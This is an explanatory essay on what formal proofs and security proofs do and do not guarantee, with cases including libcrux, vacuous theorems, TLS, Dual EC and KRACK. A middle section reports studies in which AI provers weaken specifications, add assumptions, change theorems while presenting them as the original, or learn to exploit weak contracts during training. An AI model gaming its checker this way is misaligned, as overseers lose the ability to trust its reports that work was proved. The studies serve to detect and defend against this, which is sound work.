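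In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) reported thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code and four were in specifications and proofs. One bug in the unverified code caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. In hpke-rs, a counter that numbers encrypted messages could return to zero after about 4.3 billion messages, and reusing a number can let an attacker read messages. Other findings were much milder. An error in generating one kind of key reduced its randomness from 256 bits to 251, which Kobeissi agrees is still far too much to guess.

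Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt*, a summary of the paper, describes five types of failure at the boundary. The examples here come from Kobeissi's findings:

| Type of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Platform-specific code behaves differently from its model | Substitute code for an instruction missing from some ARM processors gave wrong results |
| Code that calls a verified component omits a check or mishandles an error | hpke-rs did not reject a shared secret consisting entirely of zeros, as the standard requires |
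| A specification is consistent but omits something users need | Anyone could turn one valid signature into a different valid one, which some cryptocurrencies forbid |
| Code that joins verified components contains a slip | Key generation altered a random seed before hashing it, instead of altering the result afterward |
| The specification or the proof is wrong | A specification of ML-KEM used the wrong constant for rounding |

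The last of these is worth following in detail. ML-KEM saves space by compressing numbers to d bits. To decompress a number x, a program multiplies it by 3329, divides by 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. The usual way to round is to add half the divisor before dividing and then drop the fraction, which gives

⌊(3329x + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ⌋.

Cryspen's specification of decompression added 1664 instead of 2ᵈ⁻¹. The constant 1664 is correct for compression, where the divisor is 3329. With d = 1, the specification decompressed 0 to 832 instead of 0.

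*We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), a post by Kobeissi's firm Symbolic Software that calls Cryspen "CE Labs", slightly overstates the disagreement between the specification and the standard. It reports that they disagree on every input for d = 1, 4, 5, 10 and 11. At d = 11 they disagree on 640 of the 2,048 inputs and agree on the rest, including zero, though the specification is still plainly wrong.

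A second error in the ML-KEM specification was to add polynomials in two different representations without converting them first. In both cases, Cryspen's running program was correct and the specification was wrong, so no user got a wrong answer because of these errors. But a proof connecting the program to the specification should have failed and exposed them. It didn't, because Cryspen's build settings made the proof system, F*, accept the relevant module without checking it.

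A false lemma survived in much the same way. It stated that certain 12-bit numbers, which range from 0 to 4095, fit in a single bit. The build settings skipped slow proofs by default, and Symbolic Software found no automated job that turned them back on. Yet Cryspen's status file had "yes" in the correctness column for that module. An unchecked lemma is a premise, so this module's proof relied on a false premise. The fourth error was in ML-DSA, where a formula multiplied a number by itself instead of by a second number. Symbolic Software (2026) explained that this error made Cryspen's axioms about some processor instructions false.

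The tool that translates a program for the proof system is also a trusted component. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) demonstrated five security flaws in Rust code that Cryspen's translator, hax, converted without a warning.

### The developers' reply

Bhargavan (2026) replied for Cryspen in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* on February 12, a week after Kobeissi published the first findings. Kobeissi's firm reported the two specification errors and the false lemma the same day, so the reply doesn't address them.

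Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, argued that a proof removes whole classes of bugs from large parts of a program and lets reviewers concentrate on the rest. His main evidence is HACL*, an older library he also worked on. It has 135,000 lines of C and assembly generated from verified source code, plus 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code. In nine years of use, the team twice found errors in its specifications, but users more commonly found bugs in the connecting code. Since that code is a little over 1% of the total, one would expect most of the bugs to be elsewhere if proofs did nothing.

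He also pointed out that libcrux was a young library, still in pre-release, and that its repository documented which modules Cryspen had verified. He took personal responsibility for the ARM bug and said the company was making its documentation more precise. He asked critics to work with the developers and give them time to investigate.

Bhargavan's statement that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" is harder to assess. The two specification errors were not bugs in the running program, and there is independent evidence that the ML-KEM program works. bshastry's *cross checking post quantum kem part 2* compared several implementations, including libcrux, in about 181 million checks and found no disagreement, though *cross checking post quantum kem part 3* cautions that this number doesn't show how much of the code the tests exercised. But it is odd to call code verified if nobody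 runs its proof. Bhargavan also wrote that every change to the repository must reverify all the code. Kobeissi's account of the build settings contradicts this, and Kobeissi has the better case because the account cites specific files that anyone can inspect.

Kobeissi's findings show three kinds of problem. The ARM code, the false lemma and the ML-DSA axioms involve false premises, so proofs that depend on them lose their support, but other proofs in the library are unaffected. The ML-KEM errors are wrong specifications, so even a flawless proof from true premises would have shown only that the program matched the wrong specification. The overflowing counter in hpke-rs doesn't refute any theorem, because nobody had proved one about it.

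Cryspen's *libcrux* page introduced the library as "the formally verified crypto library", although Bhargavan acknowledged that some of it was not yet verified. A customer could reasonably have concluded from the page that the whole library was verified, even if documents deeper in the repository set out the limits.

Kobeissi has commercial interests here too. His firm, Symbolic Software, offers cryptographic audits, and in May 2026 it released a competitor to hpke-rs that it advertises as faster and smaller. These interests are a reason to discount the more heated language in the firm's posts and to suspect that he looked harder for Cryspen's mistakes than for its successes, but they don't affect whether 1664 is the right constant. Cryspen credited Kobeissi with two of the reports in an advisory, GCVE's *GHSA-435g-fcv3-8j26* (2026), and fixed two of the ML-DSA bugs he reported the following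 month.

### Checking the boundary

Kobeissi's audit method needs only a text editor and a command line. As Red Sky Alliance describes it, the auditor first searches the code and build scripts for anything that excludes code from the proofs. The auditor then compares the specification with the published standard, paying special attention to constants, conversions and limits on values. The last two steps are to confirm that the proof system checks each claim and to compare the project's public statements with its build settings. An assessor who had searched Cryspen's build scripts would have found the skipped proofs without understanding any cryptography.

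Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic code. But Amazon said openly that it had verified only portions of its libraries. It also reran its proofs automatically after every change and kept machine-readable records of what it had verified on which platforms. These practices don't make the unverified parts safe, and the security company AISLE also found memory-management errors and other bugs in Amazon's cryptographic software.

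Automatic checks matter more when an AI system writes the proofs. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes CryptoProver, an AI system that produced the internal specifications and proofs for production cryptographic code in 11.4 hours, for $467. CryptoProver had to be given a trusted library and the contracts, which specify what the code should do. Eight automatic checks look for ways it might appear to succeed without doing so, such as removing what it was supposed to prove, editing protected files, or recovering an old proof from the project's history. The designers relied on these checks wherever possible, rather than on instructions to the AI. The proofs cover the portable version of the code, but not the versions that use special processor instructions for speed.

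### Disclosing assumptions well

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* is a good example of how a prover can save an assessor much of this work. The page is written for people with a technical background but no training in formal verification. Its main assumptions include:

- About 340 lines of ARM assembly code are correct, as is the code that manages the processor's caches.
- About 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel leave it in the right initial state.
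- The hardware works as the model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- Devices that can write directly to memory are absent or behave themselves.
- For the theorem that secrets don't leak, the hardware model includes every channel through which information could escape.

The seL4 team says it knows the last assumption to be false, since the model omits timing. The theorem therefore covers only the channels in the model. The team also acknowledges that its proof checker doesn't force it to consider every necessary condition for virtual memory, so readers have to trust that the team found them all. In contrast, users of some processor types don't have to trust the compiler, because a separate tool verifies its output. According to another seL4 page, not every property holds on every platform and configuration.

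It is hard to know whether a list like this is complete. In *Which code is verified?*, a discussion on the seL4 forum, a contributor says that every piece of the kernel's C code has a proof, has an explicit assumption about it, or is never called. An assessor could ask the robot company to account for its control software in the same way.

The seL4 team sees its assumptions as a strength because they leave a few specific things to check instead of thousands of lines of code. Other people still exaggerate what the proofs guarantee, despite the careful list of assumptions. In February 2018, Murray and van Oorschot found over 8,300 pages on Google that mentioned seL4 alongside terms like "unhackable" or "bug free". The second search result for "seL4 proofs" was a page explaining that the proofs don't guarantee this.

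The developers of mlkem-native, another implementation of ML-KEM, publish an even more detailed account. They have proved that their assembly code for the two main processor families computes the right results. They have proved that their C code avoids certain errors, such as reading outside the permitted memory, but not that it gives the right answer. They manually keep the assumptions connecting the two sets of proofs consistent, and warn that a mistake there could invalidate their claims. They also warn that a user's tools may turn the assembly code into different bytes from the ones they verified. For many of these gaps, they link to a proposed improvement.

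The robot company's list of premises would fit on a page. If the company were as frank as the seL4 team, it would list the assumption that no shelf hides anyone from the camera and admit that its premise about walking speed is false.

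## Checking that the theorem is not empty

A theorem can be empty even when each premise looks reasonable by itself, so an assessor who checks the robot company's complete list of premises one by one may not notice the problem. The premises may contradict each other, or the theorem may be about a situation that never arises in the company's model. A proof checker correctly accepts such proofs because they are valid.

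### Two ways to prove nothing

Suppose the company's engineers put the robot's stopping distance on a dusty floor, 2.4 m, into the proof. A colleague adds the figure of 1.4 m from an old data sheet, and nobody notices the conflict. If n is the number of people the robot hits while moving, the company can now prove the robot safe in three lines:

1. The stopping distance is 2.4 m and also 1.4 m, so 2.4 = 1.4.
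2. Subtract 1.4 from both sides, and 1 = 0.
3. Multiply both sides by n, and n = 0.

Multiplying by 1000 − n in the last line would have proved that the robot hits exactly a thousand people. Contradictory premises can prove any claim, even without arithmetic. If they imply both a statement A and its negation, then for any claim φ, "A or φ" follows from A, and φ follows from "A or φ" and the negation of A.

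The other kind of empty theorem needs no contradiction. "Whenever a person comes into the moving robot's view, the robot stops before reaching them" has the form

for every x, if P(x) then Q(x),

which is false only if some x satisfies P but not Q. If the company's model contains shelves and pallets but no people, there is no such x, and the theorem is true. In the same model, it is also true that whenever a person comes into view, the robot speeds up.

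A condition that never arises can be acceptable. If the safety measure is a locked gate that keeps everyone out of the aisle while the robot moves, the assessor should inspect the gate. The theorem is empty when people can walk into the real aisle but the model does not include that possibility.

### Vacuous passes in hardware design

Chip designers met this problem early, through model checking, in which a program explores every state that a model of the chip can reach and reports whether a specification always holds. In 1997, Beer and colleagues at IBM's Haifa research laboratory reported that about 20% of specifications typically passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. They also said that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the chip's environment. These engineers were trying to find their own mistakes,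 so an assessor should expect some empty theorems even from a prover who does not mean to mislead.

Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi later gave a general definition of vacuous satisfaction for specifications about how a system behaves over time. A part ψ of a specification φ does not affect φ in a system if replacing ψ with any other formula makes no difference to whether the system satisfies φ. The system satisfies φ vacuously if it satisfies φ and some part of φ does not affect φ in that system.

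If ψ occurs only once, we need to try only one replacement, either "true" or "false", whichever makes φ harder to satisfy. For example, replacing the part about the brakes with "false" turns the specification "if a person comes into view, the brakes come on within 0.2 s" into "a person never comes into view". If the model satisfies that too, the original specification passed vacuously, and the result is no evidence about the brakes.

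Some specifications are vacuous for every system. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* shows that these are the specifications that have a simpler version with the same meaning. For example, every robot satisfies "if a person comes into view, then the robot stops or a person has come into view". An assessor can catch such specifications without a model of the robot.

Some vacuity warnings don't matter. Ben-David and Kupferman note in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results* that users find many vacuity results highly informative but regard others as meaningless. For example, a rule about the robot's speed in reverse passes vacuously if the robot has no reverse gear, and nobody needs to fix that.

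### Three tests

The first test is to find one situation in which all the assumptions hold. This shows that the assumptions don't lead to a contradiction, because everything that follows from them is true in that situation, and a contradiction is never true. For the original robot proof, one such situation is a person pushing a cart toward the robot at 0.25 m/s. Every assumption holds, and the robot stops with 0.3 m to spare.

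Proof tools can automate part of this. *Checking Specifications*, a guide from Certora, which makes verification tools for blockchain programs, describes a check that adds a false statement to the end of each rule and has the tool try to prove it. If the tool succeeds, no input reaches the end of the rule, so the rule passes vacuously, with no cases to check. In the guide's example, the rule makes a request that the program always rejects. Certora warns that in practice the cause is often a combination of requirements, as it was with the two stopping distances.

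An interested prover may offer a trivial situation, such as a robot driving through an empty building. So the assessor should also name the situation that matters and confirm that it can occur in the model. For the warehouse, that is someone walking toward the robot at 1.5 m/s.

The third test is to break parts of the system on purpose and see whether the proof still succeeds. If the company sets the braking rate to zero in its model and can still prove that the robot never hits anyone, the proof did not depend on the brakes. That isn't always a flaw, since a robot with two independent brakes should stay safe if one fails. But whenever breaking a part makes no difference to the proof, the assessor should be able to explain why.

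Here is how four versions of the robot proof fare:

| Version of the proof | Can all the assumptions hold together? | Can someone walk at 1.5 m/s in the model? | Does the proof fail without brakes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two conflicting stopping distances | No | No | No |
| A model with no people | Yes | No | No |
| People approach at 0.5 m/s or less | Yes | No | Yes |
| Robot limited to 1 m/s, people to 2.2 m/s | Yes | Yes | Yes |

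The company's original proof, in the third row, isn't empty, since it covers people pushing carts and depends on working brakes, but it leaves out the people the assessor is most worried about. Passing all three tests doesn't show that the premises are true. The robot in the last row could still hit someone who steps out from behind a shelf.

### When an AI system writes the specification too

These tests matter more now that AI systems write both the specification and the proof, because a system can make the proof easier by weakening the specification. Several studies from 2026 measured how often such proofs establish less than they appear to.

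The most detailed study is *VerusEval*, in which Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had AI systems write contracts and proofs for 762 small Rust programs. They used four workflows, five language models and two prompt styles, which gave 13,716 results. A contract has a precondition, which limits the inputs the program has to handle, and a postcondition, which states what must be true of its output. A tool called Verus accepted 7,081 of the results the team could evaluate.

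Only 104 of the accepted contracts, or 1.5%, were completely empty, with a precondition that no input could meet or a postcondition that every output met. Weak contracts were much more common. One program was supposed to return the shortest list in a collection. Its contract required the answer to have the right length but not to come from the collection, so a program given the lists [1, 2] and [3] could have returned [9] and still satisfied the contract.

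Only 42.3% of the accepted contracts passed all of the team's checks. For about 24%, there was firm evidence of a problem, usually a specific case where the contract was wrong. For about another 29%, the only evidence was that Verus failed to prove some part of the match with a reference contract, which can happen even when the two contracts agree. The team also flagged 61 reference contracts as suspicious and judged 36 of them probably defective. Wang and colleagues found that the workflows and models whose proofs Verus accepted most often did not consistently write better contracts.

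Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) report a more striking figure in *Verified but Vacuous*, though it needs careful reading. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier system that writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof tool. On 164 short problems, each tried ten times, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of those accepted, 94.7% had no postcondition, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a separately stated specification.

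This doesn't show that the AI was cheating. The prompt, taken from the earlier system, used an example with no postcondition, and Dafny still proved more basic things, such as that the programs finish running. Vempaty and colleagues blame reporting a single "verified" percentage. A buyer could easily take 99.1% as the share of programs proved correct.

They also built a system that rejects any program whose postcondition doesn't refer to the specification. Even so, 11.5% of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of problems and 14.8% on another. In the paper's example of how this can happen, a specification for finding the largest number in a list requires only that the answer be at least zero, so a program that always returns 0 satisfies it.

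Ordinary test cases can catch many weak contracts. Wang and colleagues made 943 altered contracts, each stricter or looser than the original in a known way, and ran their test cases on them. The tests caught 391 of the 394 contracts with an added assumption, because the assumption excluded some legitimate input. They caught only 334 of the 415 with a weakened guarantee. A test catches a weak guarantee only if it includes a wrong answer that the contract now permits, and the people writing the tests may not have thought of one. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) also reports that tests exposed weak postconditions in programs that had passed verification, and that adding statements that ought to fail helped in a few harder cases.

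### When an AI system changes the problem

Even if someone else writes the specification, an AI system may prove something different. *QED* (2026), which describes a system for proving open problems in mathematics, reports that models sometimes strengthened an assumption, weakened the conclusion or proved a special case, then presented the result as the original theorem. The proof could still be correct for the altered theorem. An AI system may also assume what it was asked to prove. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) calls added assumptions a common pattern of cheating in AI-written Verus proofs, and screens for them by comparing the assumptions in a file before and after the AI works on it.

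*LiveFMBench* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) counted such changes. The team gave open-source models 630 C programs, each with a statement to prove, and asked for the annotations a proof tool would need. The models altered the program or the statement in 9% to 73% of their answers, depending on the model and the set of problems. Excluding those answers lowered measured success by about a fifth.

Many of the changes were harmless, such as a different way of declaring a constant. Even the paper's example of cheating left the meaning of the statement unchanged. The original statement required every entry in an array to be 0, and the model's version also allowed a 1 under a condition that holds only at positions above 16 million. The array has fewer than 100,000 entries, so the exception never applies. An assessor should still reject answers like this, because it takes work to discover which changes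 are harmless.

In *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote both code and proofs for 43 software projects in Lean, with 2,705 specifications fixed in advance. The strongest agent, based on GPT-5.5, finished 27 of the projects and proved about 87% of all the specifications. Graders rejected its attempts as cheating on 14% of the specifications it failed to prove, or roughly 2% of the total.

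Ye and colleagues also found five cases in which an agent replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler one that was easier to prove things about. The replacements behaved correctly but were less efficient. Because the specification didn't mention speed, a user who needed a fast program would have had a valid proof about a program they couldn't use, although a user who cared only about right answers would have lost nothing.

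### What a hardened checker can't fix

A person who proves a theorem for their own use has reason to be suspicious if the proof comes too easily. An AI system rewarded whenever a checker accepts its proof has no such reason, and training may push it toward whatever the checker accepts. Defenders of proof assistants such as Lean reply that these tools are still much harder to cheat than most things people could train an AI system against, and that engineers can fix the remaining loopholes.

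They are right about much of the problem. Lean's *Comparator* already rejects a proof whose statement differs from the trusted one, and *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) keeps models from editing the specifications they have to meet. These protections would block most of the changes that Xu and colleagues counted.

But they don't help if the trusted statement is empty or weak. If the assessor had copied both stopping distances into the trusted file as conditions of the theorem, Comparator would have accepted the three-line proof.

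A training experiment shows what an AI system can do with such errors. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) trained a small language model on 618 Dafny tasks, rewarding it mainly for programs that verified. The model received no reward if it changed the contract or used certain ways of switching off the proof. Its average reward on new tasks rose from 0.02 to 0.58 out of 1.

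Part of that gain came from flaws in the tasks. One contract required only that the answer not be negative, and the model learned to return 0, which didn't solve the intended problem. In another task, the specification included a function that computed the answer, and the model called it, which at least gave a correct result. The researchers examined only five tasks in this way, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement was spurious. The weak contracts were ordinary flaws in a public collection of problems. Nobody had planted them to fool an assessor, yet the model learned to exploit them during training.

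A theorem can also be empty when the prover is left to fill in part of its statement. Lean's page on Comparator gives the example of a challenge in which the prover must answer "true" or "false" to whether the Riemann hypothesis holds. The prover could instead fill in "the Riemann hypothesis" and prove that the hypothesis is true exactly when it is true. Comparator would accept this, so according to the page, someone or something else must always check such answers.

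It therefore makes sense to test a statement for emptiness before trying to prove it. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes an AI system that does this and also checks each statement's meaning and numerical behavior. A statement that fails goes back for correction or to a human reviewer, and the system logs the corrections.

Ye and colleagues went further and let the agents challenge the specifications. An agent could prove that no program could meet a particular specification, or that several specifications contradicted each other, instead of proving that a program met them. These proofs exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. An assessor could likewise ask an AI system to derive a contradiction from the robot company's premises, and it would probably find the conflict between the two stopping distances quickly. If it found no contradiction, the assessor would still want to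 see a situation in which all the premises hold.

Even then, somebody has to read the statement. In a Lean community discussion (2025), the Lean developer Kim Morrison suggested publishing the claim of an AI-generated proof in a separate file, with no special notation and few or no definitions. Comparing the finished system with something its makers didn't write also helps. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes AI agents that wrote and verified security software, including a routine for deriving encryption keys that passed every proof even though its parts were in the wrong order. Defects like this could be caught only by checks weaker than proof, such as published test data, trial connections with other people's software, and people reading the specifications.

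## Testing the threat model

A proof about a system under attack can be free of contradictions and have a sensible specification, yet assume an attacker weaker than the real ones. For example, the robot company's proof assumes an attacker who uses only radio, but a real saboteur is more likely to tamper with the robot physically, perhaps with tape. Cryptographers have the most experience with this problem. They have written mathematical threat models since the 1980s, and real attackers keep doing things the models left out.

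### What a security proof shows

A typical theorem about an encryption scheme has this form:

If problem H is hard, no attacker who runs for at most t steps and makes at most q requests has more than a ½ + ε chance of telling which of two messages was encrypted.

Guessing succeeds half the time, so ε measures how much better the attack does than guessing. The requests are those the threat model lets the attacker make of honest users, such as asking them to encrypt a message the attacker chose. Nobody knows how to make such a proof unconditional. For a public-key scheme, in which anyone can encrypt with a published key, an unconditional proof would also prove P ≠ NP, an open conjecture, as Koblitz and Menezes point out in *Intractable Problems in Cryptography*.

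The usual proof is a reduction, which works like this:

1. Suppose somebody has a program A that breaks the scheme in the way the threat model describes.
2. Write a second program, R, that receives an instance of H, such as a large number to factor.
3. R disguises the instance as a run of the scheme and gives it to A. It also answers A's requests, playing the part of the honest users.
4. R turns A's successful attack into a solution of H.
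5. Since nobody can solve H in a practical amount of time, A can't exist.

The third step relies on the threat model, because R has to answer only the kinds of request that the threat model allows. If real attackers can also measure how long a reply takes, and R can't imitate those times, the proof doesn't cover an attacker who uses them.

R may also be much slower than A, or succeed less often. Suppose A takes T steps and succeeds with probability ε, while R takes T′ steps and succeeds with probability ε′. Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, define the tightness gap as

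T′ε / Tε′.

If solving H takes 2¹²⁸ steps and the gap is 1, breaking the scheme also takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. If the gap is 2⁴⁰, the proof guarantees only 2⁸⁸ steps. For one set of reasonable parameters in lattice-based cryptography, a leading approach to resisting quantum computers, Koblitz and Menezes report a gap of 2⁵⁰⁴.

If the gap is large enough, a theorem can guarantee nothing. The Blum-Blum-Shub generator produces random-looking bits by repeatedly squaring a number modulo n. A formula that holds for sufficiently large n led people to believe they could safely take 9 bits from each squaring when n has 768 bits. When Koblitz and Menezes put actual numbers into one of the best available proofs, the upper limit on the attacker's running time was a huge negative number, so the proof guaranteed security against no attacker at all.

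A loose reduction doesn't mean that an attack exists, since somebody may later find a better proof, but sometimes there is an attack. The designers of the MQDSS signature scheme warned that their proof didn't settle the security of any specific parameters. They chose parameters that were supposed to make a forgery require 2¹²⁸ operations, but in 2019 Kales and Zaverucha found a way to forge signatures in 2⁹⁵ operations without contradicting any theorem.

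### What the attacker may see, change and repeat

TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, shows how much a security proof depends on what it assumes the attacker can see. In 2001, Hugo Krawczyk proved that one method TLS used to encrypt and authenticate messages was secure, and assured users that current implementations were safe. His model left out padding, the filler that brings a message up to a standard length. Two years later, Canvel and colleagues sent altered messages and learned, perhaps from the timing, whether the recipient had rejected them for bad padding or for a bad authentication code, which let them recover some of the encrypted text.

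A 2006 revision of TLS made the timing difference much smaller. In 2011, Paterson, Ristenpart and Shrimpton proved the revised version secure on the assumption that an attacker can't tell why a message failed, and warned readers about that assumption. Two years later, AlFardan and Paterson used the small remaining difference to attack the revised version. Some cryptographers have tried to cover all such leaks by assuming that an attacker learns at most, say, half the bits of a key. Koblitz and Menezes object that nobody can ensure real attackers stay within that limit, because how much they learn depends on the device and how close they get to it.

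Two Bluetooth devices agree on a key by exchanging points on an elliptic curve. Each device then displays a six-digit code, and the owner confirms that the codes match. Yehuda Lindell published a proof in 2009 that this was secure, but it assumed that the devices computed the code from both the x- and y-coordinates of the points. Real devices used only the x-coordinates. In 2018, Biham and Neumann showed that an attacker could replace the y-coordinates of both points with zero in transit without affecting the codes. A quarter of the time, both devices ended up with the key 0, which the attacker knew.

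Attackers can also repeat an attack on many people, while the classic definitions of security for encryption and signatures cover only a single user. If an attack has probability ε of working on each of n users, its chance of working on at least one is close to nε when nε is small. With a one-in-a-million chance per user and 10,000 users, this is about 1%. The attacker can often try all of them with roughly the same effort as trying one.

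### Who generated the constants?

Programs draw secret keys from random-number generators, so anybody who can predict the generator can learn the keys. NIST made Dual EC, one such generator, a standard in 2006. It uses two fixed, public points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. There is a rule for adding points, so one can multiply a point by a whole number, but on a large curve it is infeasible to work backward from P and sP to s. Dual EC keeps a secret number s, called its state, and at each step it

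- outputs the x-coordinate of sQ, without its first 16 bits;
- replaces s with the x-coordinate of sP.

*A Security Analysis of the NIST SP 800-90 Elliptic Curve Random Number Generator* (Brown and Gjøsteen, 2007) proved the generator secure if three problems are hard. One is a standard problem about elliptic curves, and the other two were new. If the standard problem and one of the new ones are hard, and Q is a random point, nobody can feasibly tell the points sQ from random ones. The other new problem concerns the outputs that remain after the generator removes some bits.

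Brown and Gjøsteen acknowledged a weakness in the third assumption. They estimated that if the generator removes only 16 bits, a test could tell its output from random bits with an advantage of about 1 in 641. They considered this harmless for generating keys, but not for applications that need a long stream of random-looking bits.

Immediately after the main proof, they also remarked that it makes essential use of Q being random. If an attacker knows a number e for which eQ = P, then

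e(sQ) = s(eQ) = sP,

so the attacker can turn an output point into the next state. Here is a small example, ignoring the removed bits. On the curve y² = x³ + 2x + 2 modulo 17, let P be (5, 1). A designer picks e = 3 and computes Q = (16, 4), which makes 3Q equal to P. If the state is 4, the output point is 4Q = (9, 1), and the generator outputs 9. The next state is the x-coordinate of 4P = (3, 1), which is 3.

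Someone who knows e can work out from the 9 that the point is (9, 1) or (9, 16). Multiplying either point by 3 gives a point with x-coordinate 3, which is the new state. The next output is therefore the x-coordinate of 3Q, which is 5. Anybody could find e on such a small curve by trying every possibility, but on the real curve this would take far too long.

That same year, Microsoft researchers Shumow and Ferguson drew public attention to the problem in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, which pointed out that the standard did not explain where Q came from. The 16 missing bits are little protection, because an attacker can try all 65,536 possibilities and use the next output to eliminate the wrong ones. They tested this by replacing Q with a point of their own. In every experiment, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the generator's state. They stressed that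 they were not accusing NIST of planting a back door and did not know whether the designer knew e.

These findings do not conflict with the proof. An assessor could not have settled the matter by examining Q, because a point computed from a randomly chosen secret number is just as random as any other. The proof depends on the attacker not knowing how Q relates to P, and an assessor can judge that only from how Q was produced. Brown and Gjøsteen recommended deriving Q from the output of a secure hash function or block cipher. This works better here than it did against the saboteur who wanted a weak curve, because trying a million seeds would not reveal e for any of the resulting points. Shumow and Ferguson suggested giving each copy of the generator its own random Q.

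Brown worked for Certicom, a company that held patents on exploiting the back door and on avoiding it. According to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, the filings show that Certicom and the American intelligence agency NSA both knew of the back door by 2005. The archived Wikipedia article *Dual EC DRBG* names Brown as one of the two people behind the 2005 application. So a person who understood the danger helped write the proof and disclosed the condition. But the paper's abstract mentions only the three hard problems, so anyone who read no further would have missed the most important premise.

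Citing memos leaked by Edward Snowden, the *New York Times* reported in 2013 that the NSA had worked to become the standard's sole editor and that it contained a back door for the agency. NIST replied that it would not deliberately weaken a standard, but it has since withdrawn Dual EC.

### How an attack on Wi-Fi left the proofs standing

To join a WPA2 Wi-Fi network, a laptop and a router exchange four messages, called the four-way handshake, that give them a shared secret key. The laptop installs the key when it receives the third message and sends the fourth as confirmation. It then encrypts packets using the key and a counter that starts at 0 and rises by one with each packet.

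The counter must not repeat while the key stays the same. Encryption combines a message m with a stream of bits k that depends only on the key and the counter. If the laptop uses the same stream twice, then

c₁ = m₁ ⊕ k and c₂ = m₂ ⊕ k, so c₁ ⊕ c₂ = m₁ ⊕ m₂,

where ⊕ gives 1 wherever two bits differ and 0 wherever they agree. An attacker who can guess the first message can therefore read the second without knowing the key.

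*A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) proved the handshake correct, with a separate proof for each part of the protocol. *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), a post on a cryptography blog, summarizes the result as showing that, under various assumptions, the handshake produces a strong, secret key even if an attacker tampers with messages and replays them. Other cryptographers had proved the encryption secure, provided that the counter never repeats under the same key.

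In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens found an attack called KRACK. The attacker blocks the laptop's fourth message to the router. The router receives no reply, so it sends the third message again. The laptop then reinstalls the same key, which resets the counter to 0, so its next packets reuse old values.

Both theorems remain true. The attacker reads traffic without obtaining the key, so the key is as secret as the first theorem promised. The second theorem applies only if the counter doesn't repeat, and here it does. Nobody had proved that the handshake prevents this. An assessor who receives separate proofs about the parts of a system should therefore list what each part requires of the others and look for a proof of that too. (Some devices had an additional bug. On Android 6, the attack replaced the key with zeros.)

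Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, identify three simplifications in the 2005 model, any one of which would have hidden the KRACK attack. The model left out the properties of the encryption. It included only one of the protocol's counters and assumed that this counter always rises, which is not true of every device that follows the standard. It also treated the handshake as a fixed sequence of steps, without the repeated messages that the attack exploits.

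The response to KRACK is a good argument for formal proof. Vanhoef and Piessens proposed countermeasures and argued informally that they would work, and the standards body adopted a slightly different one. In 2018, Vanhoef and Piessens bypassed both their own proposal and the adopted one. Cremers and colleagues then built a more detailed model in Tamarin, a program for proving properties of protocols. The model assumes the worst case, that an attacker who sees a reused counter value immediately learns the key. Without countermeasures, the model is vulnerable to KRACK. Cremers's team proved that with two of the proposed patches, the keys stay secret and the laptop and router correctly authenticate each other.

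They also list six assumptions, such as that a device doesn't run two kinds of handshake at once in the same thread. Their proof doesn't cover timing leaks or mistakes in particular devices. For example, it doesn't cover Kr00k, a flaw that made some Wi-Fi chips keep sending data after a client had disconnected, because the fault was in the chips and not in the protocol the team had analyzed.

### The dispute over provable security

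Cases like these have kept cryptographers arguing about provable security for two decades. In *Another look at "provable security"*, Koblitz and Menezes (2007) wrote that the theorem-and-proof style of mathematics is often of limited relevance to cryptography and leads to confusing and misleading papers. The theorist Oded Goldreich had replied to an earlier online version in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006), calling their claims "utterly wrong".

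His main argument is that attackers usually do something the designer didn't expect. An engineer who builds a bridge can often rely on experience of normal conditions, but an attacker deliberately creates abnormal ones after the design is finished. Intuition is least trustworthy in this situation, so the designer should assume only that the attacker's computing ability is limited, and prove security against every strategy possible within those limits.

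Goldreich also argues that, although a proof needs assumptions, it shouldn't simply assume that the scheme is secure, because people can judge simple assumptions better than complicated ones. When researchers first defined zero-knowledge proofs, which reveal nothing except that a statement is true, they doubted whether any hard problem had one. It turned out that such proofs exist if there are functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse, which is much easier to believe.

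When a "provably secure" scheme fails, the definition may be more to blame than the proof. One old definition of secure encryption required only that nobody could discover the key. A scheme that ignores the key and sends the message unencrypted meets that definition.

Koblitz and Menezes accept that proofs make designers more precise, rule out whole classes of attack, and sometimes reveal a weakness when a step fails. They deny that they oppose proofs, and object instead to how people advertise them. They think the word "proof" suggests complete certainty and discourages outsiders from asking questions, so cryptographers should say "argument" instead. Goldreich also dislikes the phrase "provable security", but because he thinks "provable" adds nothing to the claim that a scheme is secure.

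The deeper disagreement is about what to do when a proof and common sense conflict. Koblitz and Menezes describe a setting in which cryptographers can give a tight proof if all users share one elliptic curve, but know of none if everyone picks a different curve. The proofs seem to favor sharing, but they find it absurd to think that sharing makes anyone's key safer, and conclude that relying on a tight proof to choose between designs can be foolish. Goldreich thinks it is dangerous to let intuition overrule rigorous analysis in this way, especially when the only reason to trust a scheme is a proof that depends on the detail somebody wants to change.

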